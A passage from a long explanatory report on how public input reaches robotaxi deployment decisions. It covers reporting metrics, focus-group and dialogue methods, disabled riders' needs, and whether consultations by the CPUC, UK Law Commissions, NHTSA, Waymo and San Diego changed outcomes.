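Both measures of time should count unanswered reports as still waiting. If an agency answers 40 of 100 reports within a day and ignores the rest, the median for answered reports is under a day, even though most reports got no answer. The agency should also publish how long it took to answer 90% of reports, since a median hides the worst delays. On a hotline, the wait should be measured until the caller reaches someone who can move the car, and a caller who hangs up before then should count as a failure. "Continue to monitor" shouldn't count as a decision unless it comes with a review date.

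The most revealing measure is the share of confirmed defects that people had complained about earlier, because it shows whether the public knew something useful before the regulator acted. Suppose officials confirm 20 defects in driverless cars over several years and find earlier complaints about 12 of them, a score of 60%. If staff had noticed the pattern in only three of those 12 cases, the public was reporting the defects but the agency's screening was missing most of them. If only two defects had any earlier complaints, the agency should look at its form and its publicity. Readers who already know about a defect tend to see it in unrelated complaints, so someone who doesn't know which defects were confirmed should sort the old complaints. The measure works only for defects that the public could have noticed.

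Planted reports test the whole reporting process at once. An auditor could film a staged event on a closed road, or use a real event that the company has already confirmed, and submit it as an ordinary witness would. Some tests should leave out the company's name or be in Spanish. A few senior staff would hold a sealed list of the tests and withdraw each one after screening, so that nobody wastes time investigating it. If 40 of 50 tests succeeded, the estimated success rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%, so small changes from year to year would be weak evidence of a real change.

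Test calls to hotlines need more care, because they mustn't delay a real emergency. Companies and cities could agree on a code word that lets the auditor end the call as soon as a qualified person answers. A few calls at quiet times wouldn't show much about how a hotline performs on a night like December 20, so Waymo and San Francisco would also need to run a drill in which hundreds of simulated cars request help while dispatchers keep calling, and publish how long each caller waited.

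## How are focus groups on driverless cars run, and what do they find?

Even a well-run reporting channel collects only what people choose to send. It gets no trip reports from a wheelchair user who can't get into a robotaxi, or from a night nurse waiting for a service that hasn't started. Companies and governments have to ask such people directly, for example in a focus group, which usually lasts an hour or two.

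### Surveys, hearings and dialogues

A survey can estimate how common an opinion is because many people answer the same questions. In a national survey by UC San Diego, which KPBS (2026) reported in March, over six in ten respondents said they definitely or probably wouldn't ride in a driverless car. Around 85% thought ride-hailing and delivery workers would lose jobs if such cars became common. But researchers can't easily learn from a questionnaire what would change a particular person's mind.

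Focus groups help researchers learn why people hold their views on driverless cars, but they don't reliably show what percentage of the public shares those views. If someone says she would never get into a robotaxi, the moderator can ask what she is afraid of, and the other participants can disagree with her.

A public dialogue often takes several days, which leaves time for subjects most people haven't thought much about. At a public hearing, such as San Francisco's on Waymo in March 2026, officials question witnesses on the record. Nobody recruits a balanced audience, so those who come tend to have the most at stake.

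### How researchers run a group

Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups in Australia, with 16 people in all, to learn what blind and low-vision passengers would need from a driverless car. Their paper, *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, describes the method in unusual detail.

The researchers recruited participants through a public community group and through blindness organisations' emails and newsletters, after disability advocates checked that blind people could use the forms. They left out anyone with a valid driving licence or chronic motion sickness. Each participant received a $100 grocery card and could bring a guide dog or a support worker.

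Moderators often aim for six to ten people in a focus group, so that people disagree but everyone can speak. Ma and colleagues had at most three per group, partly because the discussion continued in a moving van. A human drove the van without talking to the passengers, to imitate a driverless car.

A discussion guide lists the topics in order, usually from the general to the specific. Ma's groups talked for 30 minutes about how they got around and what they expected of driverless cars, then for 50 minutes on the road and another 50 back in the lab. Wording also matters, because a question like "Would you feel safer without a driver?" suggests an answer. Asking "When did you last feel unsafe in a car at night?" encourages people to describe an experience instead. The researchers may have biased the opening discussion by playing a promotional video about Waymo during it.

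The moderator asks quiet people for their opinions and follows up on vague remarks. The researchers then transcribe the recordings and code them, which means labelling each passage by its subject, such as "wants to know why the car braked". Three members of Ma's team coded the same 40 minutes separately, compared their labels and agreed on an initial 67. One of them then coded all the remaining transcripts, and each of the others coded half as a check. The team sorted the resulting 591 labelled passages into four themes.

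Other researchers begin with categories from an existing theory, an approach called directed content analysis. *Assessing Veterans’ Lived Experiences After Exposure to an Autonomous Shuttle* (2025), a preprint on focus groups in Florida, used this approach. Starting with existing categories makes studies easier to compare, but a coder may overlook something that fits none of them.

Researchers commonly stop adding groups when new ones raise no new issues, a point called saturation. This works for common worries, but discussions may seem to reach saturation long before anyone raises a rare one. If 10% of residents have a worry and would mention it, six groups of eight randomly chosen residents have only a 0.6% chance of missing it (0.9 multiplied by itself 48 times). If only 1% have it and would mention it, the chance of missing it is 62%.

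### Why recruitment has to be deliberate

Suppose that 3% of a city's residents use wheelchairs, which is an assumed figure. A randomly chosen resident then has a 97% chance of not using one, and the chance that a group of eight includes no wheelchair user is:

0.97⁸ = 0.78, or 78%

Eight such groups have 64 members, and the chance that none of them uses a wheelchair is still 0.97⁶⁴, or 14%. On average there would be about two wheelchair users, quite possibly in different groups, where each would be the only one among eight people. An organiser who relied on chance would have to recruit 99 people to be 95% sure of including at least one.

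It is much easier to invite six wheelchair users to a group of their own. Even then, recruiters shouldn't assume that each person has only one disability. DREDF (2025), an American disability rights organisation, points out that many people have more than one. A wheelchair user with low vision, for example, might need both a ramp and spoken directions to it.

Focus groups also need to account for differences between riders and non-riders. For *Trust in the wild* (2026), Guirado, Oum and colleagues surveyed 811 people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had encountered driverless cars. Of the robotaxi passengers, 82% trusted the cars to be safe, compared with 43–45% of the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who hadn't ridden in one. Part of this gap probably exists because people who already trusted the cars were more willing to ride in them. Whatever the cause, a company that recruited only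 through its own app would get a much more trusting group than one that recruited people on the street.

### The British dialogue of 2018

The British government has commissioned two large public dialogues on driverless vehicles, with much of the discussion held in small groups. The first took place in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes between October and December 2018. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) reports that 158 people attended at least two of three workshops, which lasted an evening, a full day and a half-day.

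The recruiters set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and social class, and looked for a mix of drivers and non-drivers. They described the subject only as "The future of transport", so that people would be less likely to sign up because they were keen on driverless cars. At the workshops, participants questioned officials and specialists. Each participant also chose five concerns from a list of 33, such as affordability or road safety, and judged whether these would get better or worse in three imagined futures.

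Most participants were positive overall, with conditions. They wanted the vehicles to be safe and available to everyone, including people in the countryside, and wanted to know who would be responsible after a crash. Answering their questions didn't end their concerns, because people thought of new problems as they understood more. Many were reluctant to share vehicles unless it cut the cost of a journey by at least 25–50%.

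Some participants tried a simulator, a self-driving pod or a highly automated car. This made driverless roads seem further in the future to some of them, because the pod went at ten miles an hour and the car had a safety driver.

The researchers had expected older and rural people to be warier, but they found no consistent pattern. McCool warns that 158 people may have been too few to reveal one. The warning seems justified, because a later survey of over 1,000 people by D-RISK, a British research project, found clear differences by age.

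### The Great Self-Driving Exploration

Everyone in the second dialogue took a ride. According to the Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023), researchers recruited 264 people in rural Alnwick, urban Manchester and the town of Taunton in 2022, and 241 completed the programme. The recruits included six extra groups of 12, among them teenagers, people over 65, and people with disabilities or long-term conditions that limited their mobility.

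The workshops took place over three consecutive weeks. In the first, participants discussed local transport and watched experts argue different sides. In the second, they rode in a six-seat shuttle and a two-seat pod, both with safety staff. In the third, they played a role-playing game in which they chose whether to promote or restrict driverless vehicles.

Participants wanted a gradual rollout that began with public transport, at fares no higher than those they already paid. They were less sure where the vehicles should be used, and each group knew the difficulties of its own streets. Rural and small-town participants thought the vehicles would suit cities better, while people in Manchester thought they would suit the countryside and towns.

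Opinions did change after the rides, though not for everyone:

- Workshop participants were already comfortable with the vehicles beforehand and stayed that way. Women started out less comfortable than men but drew roughly level after riding.
- Passers-by and other members of the public, who could ride without joining the workshops, became more comfortable by a statistically significant margin.
- Sudden stops and software glitches disappointed some riders and could harden the doubts of people who were already sceptical. A few sceptics took the presence of safety staff as proof that the technology wasn't ready.

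While 450 members of the public answered the survey before riding, only 352 answered it afterwards. If riders who disliked the trip were more likely to skip the second survey, the improvement would look larger than it was.

Over the whole programme, the ride did more than information alone to make workshop participants comfortable. Participants who started without an opinion usually ended with a favourable one, while those who already had a good or bad opinion tended to keep it.

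The information given to participants also influenced their views. They were most impressed by the high share of collisions in which human error plays a part, and for the rest of the programme they broadly assumed that driverless vehicles could make roads safer. The statistic alone doesn't support that conclusion, because software could avoid every drunk-driving crash and still cause new kinds of crashes that no human would.

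### D-RISK and rare driving situations

D-RISK, a £3 million project with funding from the government agency Innovate UK, collected "edge cases" from the public, which are unusual and possibly dangerous situations that a driverless car has to handle. Its online survey ran from December 2020 to February 2021 and received 1,034 usable responses. People described the situation, what they did, what others did and how it ended.

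They supplied 411 edge cases, about 30% of them near misses, and the project added the stories to a library for testing driving software. Developers could then learn from near misses without waiting for a robotaxi to have one.

Five online focus groups followed in spring 2021, with 46 participants in total. Participants rated the technology, watched simulated driving and talked about their own edge cases. One was enthusiastic about driverless cars on motorways but not in towns. Another, who rode a scooter, was "frightened to death" of them and didn't know how they were supposed to work. A developer could give the scooter rider more information, but driving in towns is a hard engineering problem.

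In a blind test within the survey, respondents watched pairs of simulated clips, one showing a human's response to a real situation and the other showing the software's. On a scale from 0 (dangerous) to 10 (safe), they gave the software 4.8 and the human 2.2 for a sudden stop, 5.0 and 2.6 for overtaking a bicycle, and 5.7 and 3.2 for a right turn. They rated the software safer than the human each time, but only near the middle of the scale. These three reconstructed events can't show how the software would compare with ordinary drivers in general.

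Two-thirds of the survey's respondents were men. D-RISK weighted the answers by age and gender to correct this, but those weights can't correct for other differences between people who click on a social media post about driverless cars and the rest of the public.

### What people say where robotaxis already run

British participants were mostly imagining a driverless service, while people in San Francisco or Phoenix can describe a real one. But much of the recent evidence from such places comes from interviews and surveys rather than focus groups. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users. The riders liked the consistent driving and the privacy, but complained that the service was inflexible and gave poor explanations. They also worried about emergencies.

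Blind riders are often enthusiastic. In The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026), a 28-year-old man who can't drive describes travelling an hour across the bay just to ride in a Waymo by himself. Stanley (2025) writes in *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence* that part of the appeal is that no driver can refuse her guide dog.

Participants in the Australian groups raised concerns that such enthusiasm can leave out. They told Ma and colleagues that they were used to trusting drivers they couldn't see, so trusting a driverless car wouldn't be very different. But they still wanted to be able to ask why the car had braked hard, and one feared that a door that opened by itself would hit him. They didn't want constant commentary, and two said that descriptions of things they couldn't see felt like mockery. A sighted designer might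 well have included such descriptions, thinking they would help.

One man in those groups said a couple of honks weren't enough to help him find a parked robotaxi. In Double Tap's *Blind User Reports Accessibility Gaps in Zoox Robotaxi*, Kevin Chao, who has used three companies' cars, praises Waymo for letting riders find the vehicle by sound. The two may have different streets in mind. A company could test how well sound works by timing blind people as they look for a car in traffic.

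Wheelchair users have a more basic problem in getting a driverless ride. NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* reports that in some cities Waymo works with local organisations to offer wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but these have human drivers. The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's letter to city leaders, *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), also raises the needs of people who rely on a driver's help. *Don’t Keep Us Out of the Revolution!*, based on interviews with disability organisations in California, found mixed reactions to robotaxis. A focus group of only blind riders would probably miss most of this.

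Some focus groups have included older people who had ridden in the cars. Waymo (2021) describes a Phoenix pilot, run from September 2019 to March 2020, in which people aged 65 and over and disabled people rode in Waymo's cars with a specialist in the driver's seat. The research included two focus groups. Participants felt safe, but they had volunteered and were riding with a specialist.

In another post, Waymo (2021) describes focus groups with its own employees who cycle. In the Bay Area survey, 63% of pedestrians and cyclists worried about the system malfunctioning, compared with 45% of passengers. Waymo's employees may share that worry, but they know more than most cyclists about how the cars work and have a reason to want them to succeed.

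### Example: a night service in a residential area

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to run cars from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. in a district with a hospital and few night buses. It could hold eight focus groups of six people: two for residents of the streets where cars might wait, and one each for night workers, women who travel alone, wheelchair users, blind people, older people and cyclists. To recruit the residents, it should write to every address on those streets instead of advertising in its app. The night workers will need an afternoon session.

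The moderator should begin with people's own nights and journeys, which they know far better than they know robotaxis:

| Whom to ask | Question | Decision it could change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | What wakes you at night now? | Where cars wait and when they may honk | Noise at bedroom windows and honks per night, before and during a trial |
| Night workers | How did you get home from your last late shift? | Hours of service and pickup points | Waiting times by hour and requests the company couldn't meet |
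| Women travelling alone | What should happen if someone blocks the car? | Instructions for remote staff | Time until a person answers and until the car can leave |
| Wheelchair users | What happened the last time you booked a ride at night? | Number of accessible vehicles on duty | Their waiting times compared with other riders' |
| Blind people | What must you know before choosing where to get out? | Drop-off points and spoken information | Distance to the door and obstacles on the way |
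| Older people | When is a short walk to the car too far? | Maximum walk to a pickup point | Actual walking distances, slopes and lighting |
| Cyclists | Where do cars force you to swerve? | Streets to avoid and places to stop | Passing distances and stops in cycle lanes |

The question about a blocked car comes from a concern that community groups in San Francisco raised with Uber, according to the journalist John Lorinc. They asked what would happen if an abuser stood in front of a car in which a woman was trying to escape. A robotaxi normally stops for a person in the road. The question for blind people draws on Bloomquist's *Improving Accessibility of Fully Automated Driving Systems*, which found that they need to know about walking distances and tripping hazards before they can choose a drop-off point.

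Before the first group meets, the company should write down which decisions are still open and drop any question whose answer couldn't affect those decisions. For example, if it has already signed a lease for the only parking lot, it shouldn't ask residents where the cars should wait.

The groups will probably disagree. Residents may want the cars to wait half a mile away, which at 15 miles an hour would add two minutes to a nurse's wait for her ride home. A two-week trial could show whether moving the cars makes residents' bedrooms quieter and how much longer riders wait, but not whether the trade-off is fair. The company could take the results back to both groups and ask again.

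### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness of focus groups is their small samples. If three people in a group of eight (38%) oppose the night service, the true share of residents who oppose it could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, even if the eight were a random sample and didn't influence one another. McCool therefore wrote "most" or "some" instead of giving percentages for what people said in discussion. A small group can still reveal specific problems, since one wheelchair user is enough to establish that a steep kerb makes a pickup point useless. If the company needs to know how many people object, it should follow the groups with a survey.

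One confident speaker can also make a room seem unanimous. A moderator can reduce this problem by asking everyone to write down an answer before anyone speaks. The analyst should also record who said what, since five complaints about noise could all come from one person. Researchers in the 2018 dialogue mostly couldn't do this because they took notes on groups rather than individuals. Participants in the dialogue also voted on keypads, and the votes were more positive than the discussions, perhaps because people found it more worthwhile to talk about their worries.

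Critics also doubt the value of opinions about something people have never tried, and those opinions do change. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), from a San Francisco advocacy group, puts net support for driverless cars in the city at −7% in September 2023 and +38% in July 2025. Giving participants a ride first helps, but a slow shuttle with staff aboard is a poor substitute for a car with no one else in it at 2 a.m. It is usually safer to ask people about things they know, such as their street, job or disability, and to repeat the groups once the service is running.

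Sponsor influence is harder to remove because the sponsor often chooses the questions. The 2018 dialogue originally included a question about the government's role in developing and introducing the technology. After talking to policy officials and others, the organisers gave it lower priority to make time to discuss vehicle sharing. The Exploration had a manufacturer, Aurrigo, as a partner, and one of its aims was to support later efforts to get people to accept the technology. The published results don't show whether participants would have reached the same conclusions without these influences.

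A sponsor can also influence how answers are presented. Waymo published a survey in which a San Franciscan, talking about cars in general, said that crossing the street felt like "cheating death". The company followed its discussion of such fears with "Luckily, fully autonomous vehicles have the potential to make our roads safer".

Recruitment can depend on the sponsor. Waymo set up an accessibility network with 13 organisations (Waymo, 2022), and its membership page now also lists groups for older people. Researchers would naturally ask many of the original 13 for help finding disabled participants. These organisations may be willing to criticise Waymo, but researchers should also recruit through groups with no tie to the company.

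The 2018 dialogue had a partial safeguard. The group that checked its materials included a road safety charity, a walking and cycling charity, Age UK and members of a disabled people's transport committee, alongside carmakers. However, a government official chaired the group, and it could only advise. For the night service, the company could pay an outside organisation to run the focus groups, let residents add questions to the guide, and agree in advance that the organisation will publish the findings even if they are unwelcome.

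## When has public advice changed a deployment decision?

A focus group can have a fair mix of participants and an independent organiser and still not change a company's plans. To see whether its advice had any effect, people have to look at the later decision about whether, where, when or on what conditions a service could run.

### A test for influence

There is good evidence that advice changed a decision if:

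1. The decision was still open when the advice arrived.
2. The decision-maker answered the advice and gave reasons for accepting or rejecting it.
3. A matching change followed on a known date.

Suppose residents tell a robotaxi company in March that its horns wake them. If the company replies in April that it will quieten the horns at night and releases the software in May, the residents can reasonably take some credit, but not if the software came out in February, before they complained. If the company released it in May without explanation, it may have been responding to the residents, the city council or its own engineers.

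This test will miss some influence, since officials sometimes adopt an idea without saying where they got it. It can also overstate influence, because a company may welcome advice to do something it had already planned.

### California's 2023 vote

In May 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) published draft decisions that would let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The commission postponed the vote twice. On August 10, after more than six hours of public comment, it approved both companies' requests by three votes to one. In its written decisions, it discussed and rejected the formal protests, including the city's.

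People had also been sending the commission written comments. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 of them, containing 2,283 sentences. Most of the writers seemed to know the cars from the street rather than as passengers. Nordhoff developed a list of themes from the comments, gave each theme a set of keywords, and had a program count the sentences that contained at least two of them:

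| What people objected to | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Collisions and other dangerous encounters | 76 |
| No driver to make eye contact or gesture | 76 |
| Congestion and blocked vehicles, including ambulances | 52 |
| Poor access for disabled and older people | 51 |
| Surveillance by the cars' cameras and microphones | 42 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 |
| Too little public say in the decision | 25 |
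| Empty driving, energy use and pollution | 21 |
| Lost jobs | 19 |
| Harm to public transport, walking and cycling | 17 |
| Nobody to hold liable | 16 |
| Illegal driving | 0 |
| Companies not sharing performance data | 0 |

The zeros in the table are misleading because the keyword search missed relevant sentences. One person wrote that a Cruise car "ran a stop sign", but the keywords for illegal driving included red lights and not stop signs, so the sentence wasn't counted. Nordhoff also made the demand for performance data a theme after reading the comments, so at least some people must have raised it. The counts total 422, including one sentence that matched a theme about safety benefits. That is fewer than one in five of the sentences. The table therefore gives a fair idea of what people worried about, but it is unreliable for judging how many people had each worry.

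Some of the comments may also have come too late to influence the decision, because Nordhoff's sample runs to August 13, three days after the vote.

The expansion went ahead despite the objections. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the California DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. In October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Commenters had already described the dangers that both measures dealt with, but the DMV acted after a crash each time. The decision met the first two conditions of the test, at least formally, but failed the third.

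Local governments then tried to get the power to regulate driverless cars themselves. By March 2024, the city councils of San Francisco, Oakland and Los Angeles and the boards of two counties had backed Senate Bill 915, which would have given them that power, according to a press release from the Teamsters (2024), a union that campaigned for the bill. The CPUC approved Waymo's expansion in Los Angeles and the San Francisco area that same month. The bill didn't become law.

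### British law

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise governments on law reform, held three consultations before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The third ran from December 2020 to March 2021, when almost anything in the law could still be changed. The Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022) gives respondents a much fuller answer than most people who give advice receive. It goes through the responses question by question and says they "informed the recommendations" in the final report.

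Recommendations that the responses reversed are harder to find. The Commissions asked, for example, whether a car should count as self-driving only if its user doesn't have to monitor the road but can respond to a clear, timely request to take over. Of the 84 who answered, 50 agreed and six disagreed. Many of the rest had reservations, and 28 respondents were concerned about how long a person needs to work out what is happening before taking the wheel.

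The Commissions had also proposed that the car should vibrate as well as flash and beep when it needs help, so that people with hearing loss would notice. Respondents didn't come up with this idea, but they overwhelmingly supported designing for people with hearing loss, and their support may have kept the idea from being dropped.

Respondents are more likely to have had real influence in a dispute about stopping. The Commissions had decided against requiring every self-driving car to be able to reach a safe stop if its user ignored the request, and a significant minority of respondents objected. In the definition the Commissions printed alongside the responses, the car brings itself to a stop. The objectors may have contributed to this wording, or the Commissions may have carried it over from earlier work.

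Respondents also wanted local transport authorities to have a prominent role. Under the Act, a company can get a permit for a service resembling a taxi only if the local taxi licensing authority consents. San Francisco and Austin don't have this power over robotaxis. The law matches the advice well here, but ministers might have given local authorities a role even if nobody had asked.

Most of the respondents quoted on these questions were insurers, law firms, transport bodies and companies. Ordinary residents took part mainly through the two government dialogues, and the evidence that these changed the law is weaker. Participants in 2018 wanted to know who would be responsible after a crash, which the Act covers, but the government had asked the Commissions to review that subject before the workshops began. People in the second dialogue took their rides in 2022, after the consultations had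 closed. They could still have influenced the bill that ministers introduced in 2023, though the government doesn't appear to have published a list of what it changed because of them.

The Act requires ministers to consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety before issuing the statement of safety principles. But ministers choose which organisations to consult, and they don't have to hold another public dialogue.

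### Companies' own decisions

A robotaxi company can change its service much faster than Parliament can change the law, but it usually says less about its reasons. In one of the clearer examples, from August 2024, angry neighbours of a Waymo parking lot in San Francisco complained that the cars honked at one another in the middle of the night. Waymo explained that it had programmed its cars to honk at vehicles reversing towards them and hadn't expected this to happen so often in its own lots. It changed the software that month. The decision was still open, the company answered the complaints and the change has a known date, but the neighbours were asking for a fault to be fixed more than advising on a plan.

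Changes to accessibility are harder to trace to public advice. Waymo has a network of disability organisations, but it doesn't appear to have published what they advised, how it replied and when it made any resulting changes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the network suggested features such as the sound that helps blind riders find the car, or whether Waymo's engineers had already planned them.

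Similarly, on pickup points, Waymo credited rider feedback, not a panel, for its clearer information about where the car might pull over. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a robotaxi company changing its hours of service on the advice of a residents' group.

Companies could answer many of these questions by publishing a short log of suggestions, replies and dates. The log would also show which suggestions they had refused, which may be one reason they don't publish one.

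### The comments on Zoox

NHTSA must invite public comments before granting the kind of exemption at issue for Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It must also publish its decision afterwards, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In March NHTSA (2026) asked whether it should grant the exemption and what conditions it should attach. It received 120 comments, compared with fourteen on its crash reporting order.

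Cyclists, road safety organisations, disability groups and right-wing women's groups supported Zoox, while transport unions opposed it, according to Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026). The American Council of the Blind backed the company in *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine, suggests that the unions presented their fears about jobs as safety concerns. The unions certainly wanted to protect jobs, but some of their questions matter regardless of who asks them, such as how passengers would get out after a system failure.

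The longest list of requests among these comments is in the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO's *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026). This federation of transport unions asked NHTSA to refuse the exemption or, failing that, to impose strict conditions. NHTSA granted it in July. Several of the conditions, as described in Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* and by Carrier Management (2026), resemble what the unions wanted:

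| What the unions asked for | What NHTSA required |
|---|---|
| Zoox keeps operational control of its cars at all times | Trained remote assistants are always available, and Zoox can order every car to stop |
| NHTSA approves changes to where and when the cars drive in advance | Zoox operates under an authorisation that NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke |
| Zoox reports any significant departure from expected performance | Zoox reports monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and separately on crashes |
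| Zoox reports on its safety workforce | Remote operators must be in the United States |
| Zoox doesn't market the cars to public transport agencies | Neither account mentions such a condition |

The unions' comments can't fully explain the resemblance, because NHTSA announced its system of adjustable authorisations in June 2025, nine months before it asked for comments on Zoox. The unions may have influenced the authorisation's terms, but NHTSA had other reasons for asking for the data. The law firm Baker Donelson says the agency wanted it to help write a national standard. Zoox must also report inappropriate stops on the road, a problem NHTSA had raised with the whole industry that same month.

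On the main question, the unions said Zoox hadn't shown that its car was as safe as one that met all the standards. NHTSA (2026) disagreed, finding that the car was at least as safe overall as a compliant one, and made the exemption effective from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028. The unions had also urged the agency to write rules for driverless cars before exempting any company from the existing ones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that he expected the first such rules by the end of the Trump administration, so Zoox could be operating commercially for some time before those rules exist.

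NHTSA can still change the conditions in response to how the cars behave, so later reports from the public could have an effect. But in describing the process, the agency gives the example of a manufacturer asking for a change and doesn't promise another round of comments. Someone who wanted a say in where Zoox drives in 2027 might therefore have needed to comment in the spring of 2026.

### San Diego's call for safeguards

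Waymo announced in November 2025 that it was coming to San Diego. In January 2026, the board of the regional transit agency voted 12–1 to oppose the expansion unless it came with local regulation or oversight, and agreed to send letters of protest to the CPUC and the DMV, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). The state approved the service anyway. Trevellyan reports in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) that Waymo was already carrying passengers when the city council passed its own resolution on September 14.

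The council asked California to restore local control over driverless passenger services. It also wanted companies to obey local noise laws, drive empty less often, use loading zones only for active loading, protect residents' data and keep charging sites away from homes, schools and hospitals. KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists these requests from the sponsors' statement. The list omits help for disabled passengers, although the city's accessibility board had raised it.

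California hasn't returned the power to cities. Governor Newsom signed a law on emergency response that September, but the legislature had passed it before San Diego voted. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November, citing construction zones. Neither measure is good evidence that the council changed anything.

The council also asked the San Diego County Regional Airport Authority, an independent agency that issues permits for ground transport at the airport, to keep driverless cars out. Marni von Wilpert, who co-sponsored the resolution, sits on the authority's board, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Should the San Diego airport ban robotaxis?*. The article's panel of local economists mostly opposed a ban. One of them, James Hamilton, suggested confining driverless taxis to dedicated stations and charging them a higher fee. The authority doesn't appear to have announced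 a decision, but it could adopt Hamilton's compromise without waiting for the state.

### Does consultation do more than win acceptance?

Applied to all these cases, the test gives the following results:

| Case | Was the decision open? | Did the decision-maker answer? | Did a dated change follow? | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California vote, 2023 | Formally | Yes, by rejecting the protests | No | None on the result |
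| Law Commissions' consultation | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, in 2022 and 2024 | Documented in general, unclear for most details |
| British public dialogues | Partly | No published list of changes | Matching provisions only | Not documented |
| Waymo's honking, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the same month | Documented, for complaints |
| Waymo's disability network | Probably | Not in public | Not traceable | Not documented |
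| Zoox exemption, 2026 | Yes, but NHTSA had chosen the oversight system | Yes on safety | Yes, some matching conditions | Possible |
| San Diego resolution, 2026 | Not for Waymo's launch; yes at the airport | Not by the state | Not yet | None so far |

Critics say that exercises like these mostly win acceptance for decisions already made. The dates give this view considerable support. In California, the commission proposed its decision in May and heard from the public in August, and San Diego's council voted after the cars had arrived. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on guidance it had already published for exemption applicants. Public acceptance was also an aim of the second British dialogue.

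Research can have the same bias. Nordhoff argues that most studies ask how to get people to accept driverless cars and treat resistance as a side issue. She opens her own paper by warning that resistance could prevent the cars from being used, but then argues that it often reflects legitimate concerns and deserves equal weight. She cites wind farm research that found less local resistance where people shared the benefits, could take part in the decision and trusted the developers. If the same is true of driverless cars, a hearing where residents can speak but have no realistic chance of changing the plan might do little to reduce opposition.

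However, a draft published before a hearing doesn't prove that officials had already made up their minds, because people need a proposal to comment on. Officials can also be right to reject popular advice. Waymo's own figures show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. If those figures are roughly right, keeping Waymo out in 2023 because of public opposition might have made the streets less safe.

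Defenders of consultation argue, with good evidence, that it finds needs engineers miss. San Francisco's commenters pointed out that a disabled or older passenger may need someone to fasten a seat belt or carry shopping to the door. Drivers do these things without anyone specifying them, so an engineer who replaces the driver could easily forget them. Another example comes from the Australian focus groups, where blind passengers disliked constant commentary.

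But companies don't always meet the needs that people identify. Commenters objected to poor access in 2023, and in some cities Waymo's wheelchair-accessible rides still come with a human driver. Consultation does produce useful information, as its defenders say, but the critics are mostly right that it has rarely affected whether a service goes ahead. People seem to have had more success with narrower requests that cost the company little, such as stopping the honking.

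Two Minnesota cities have tried to act before commercial service begins. Mass Transit's *MN: St. Paul seeks study of autonomous vehicles like Waymo* reports that Minneapolis's council voted 7–6 to require a human safety monitor in every driverless car, but the mayor vetoed the rule and the council couldn't override the veto. St. Paul's council voted 7–0 in October 2026 for a study with advice from transport workers, disability advocates and others. The council wants the city to set standards before service starts, and the study must also establish how much authority the city has to license and regulate the companies.
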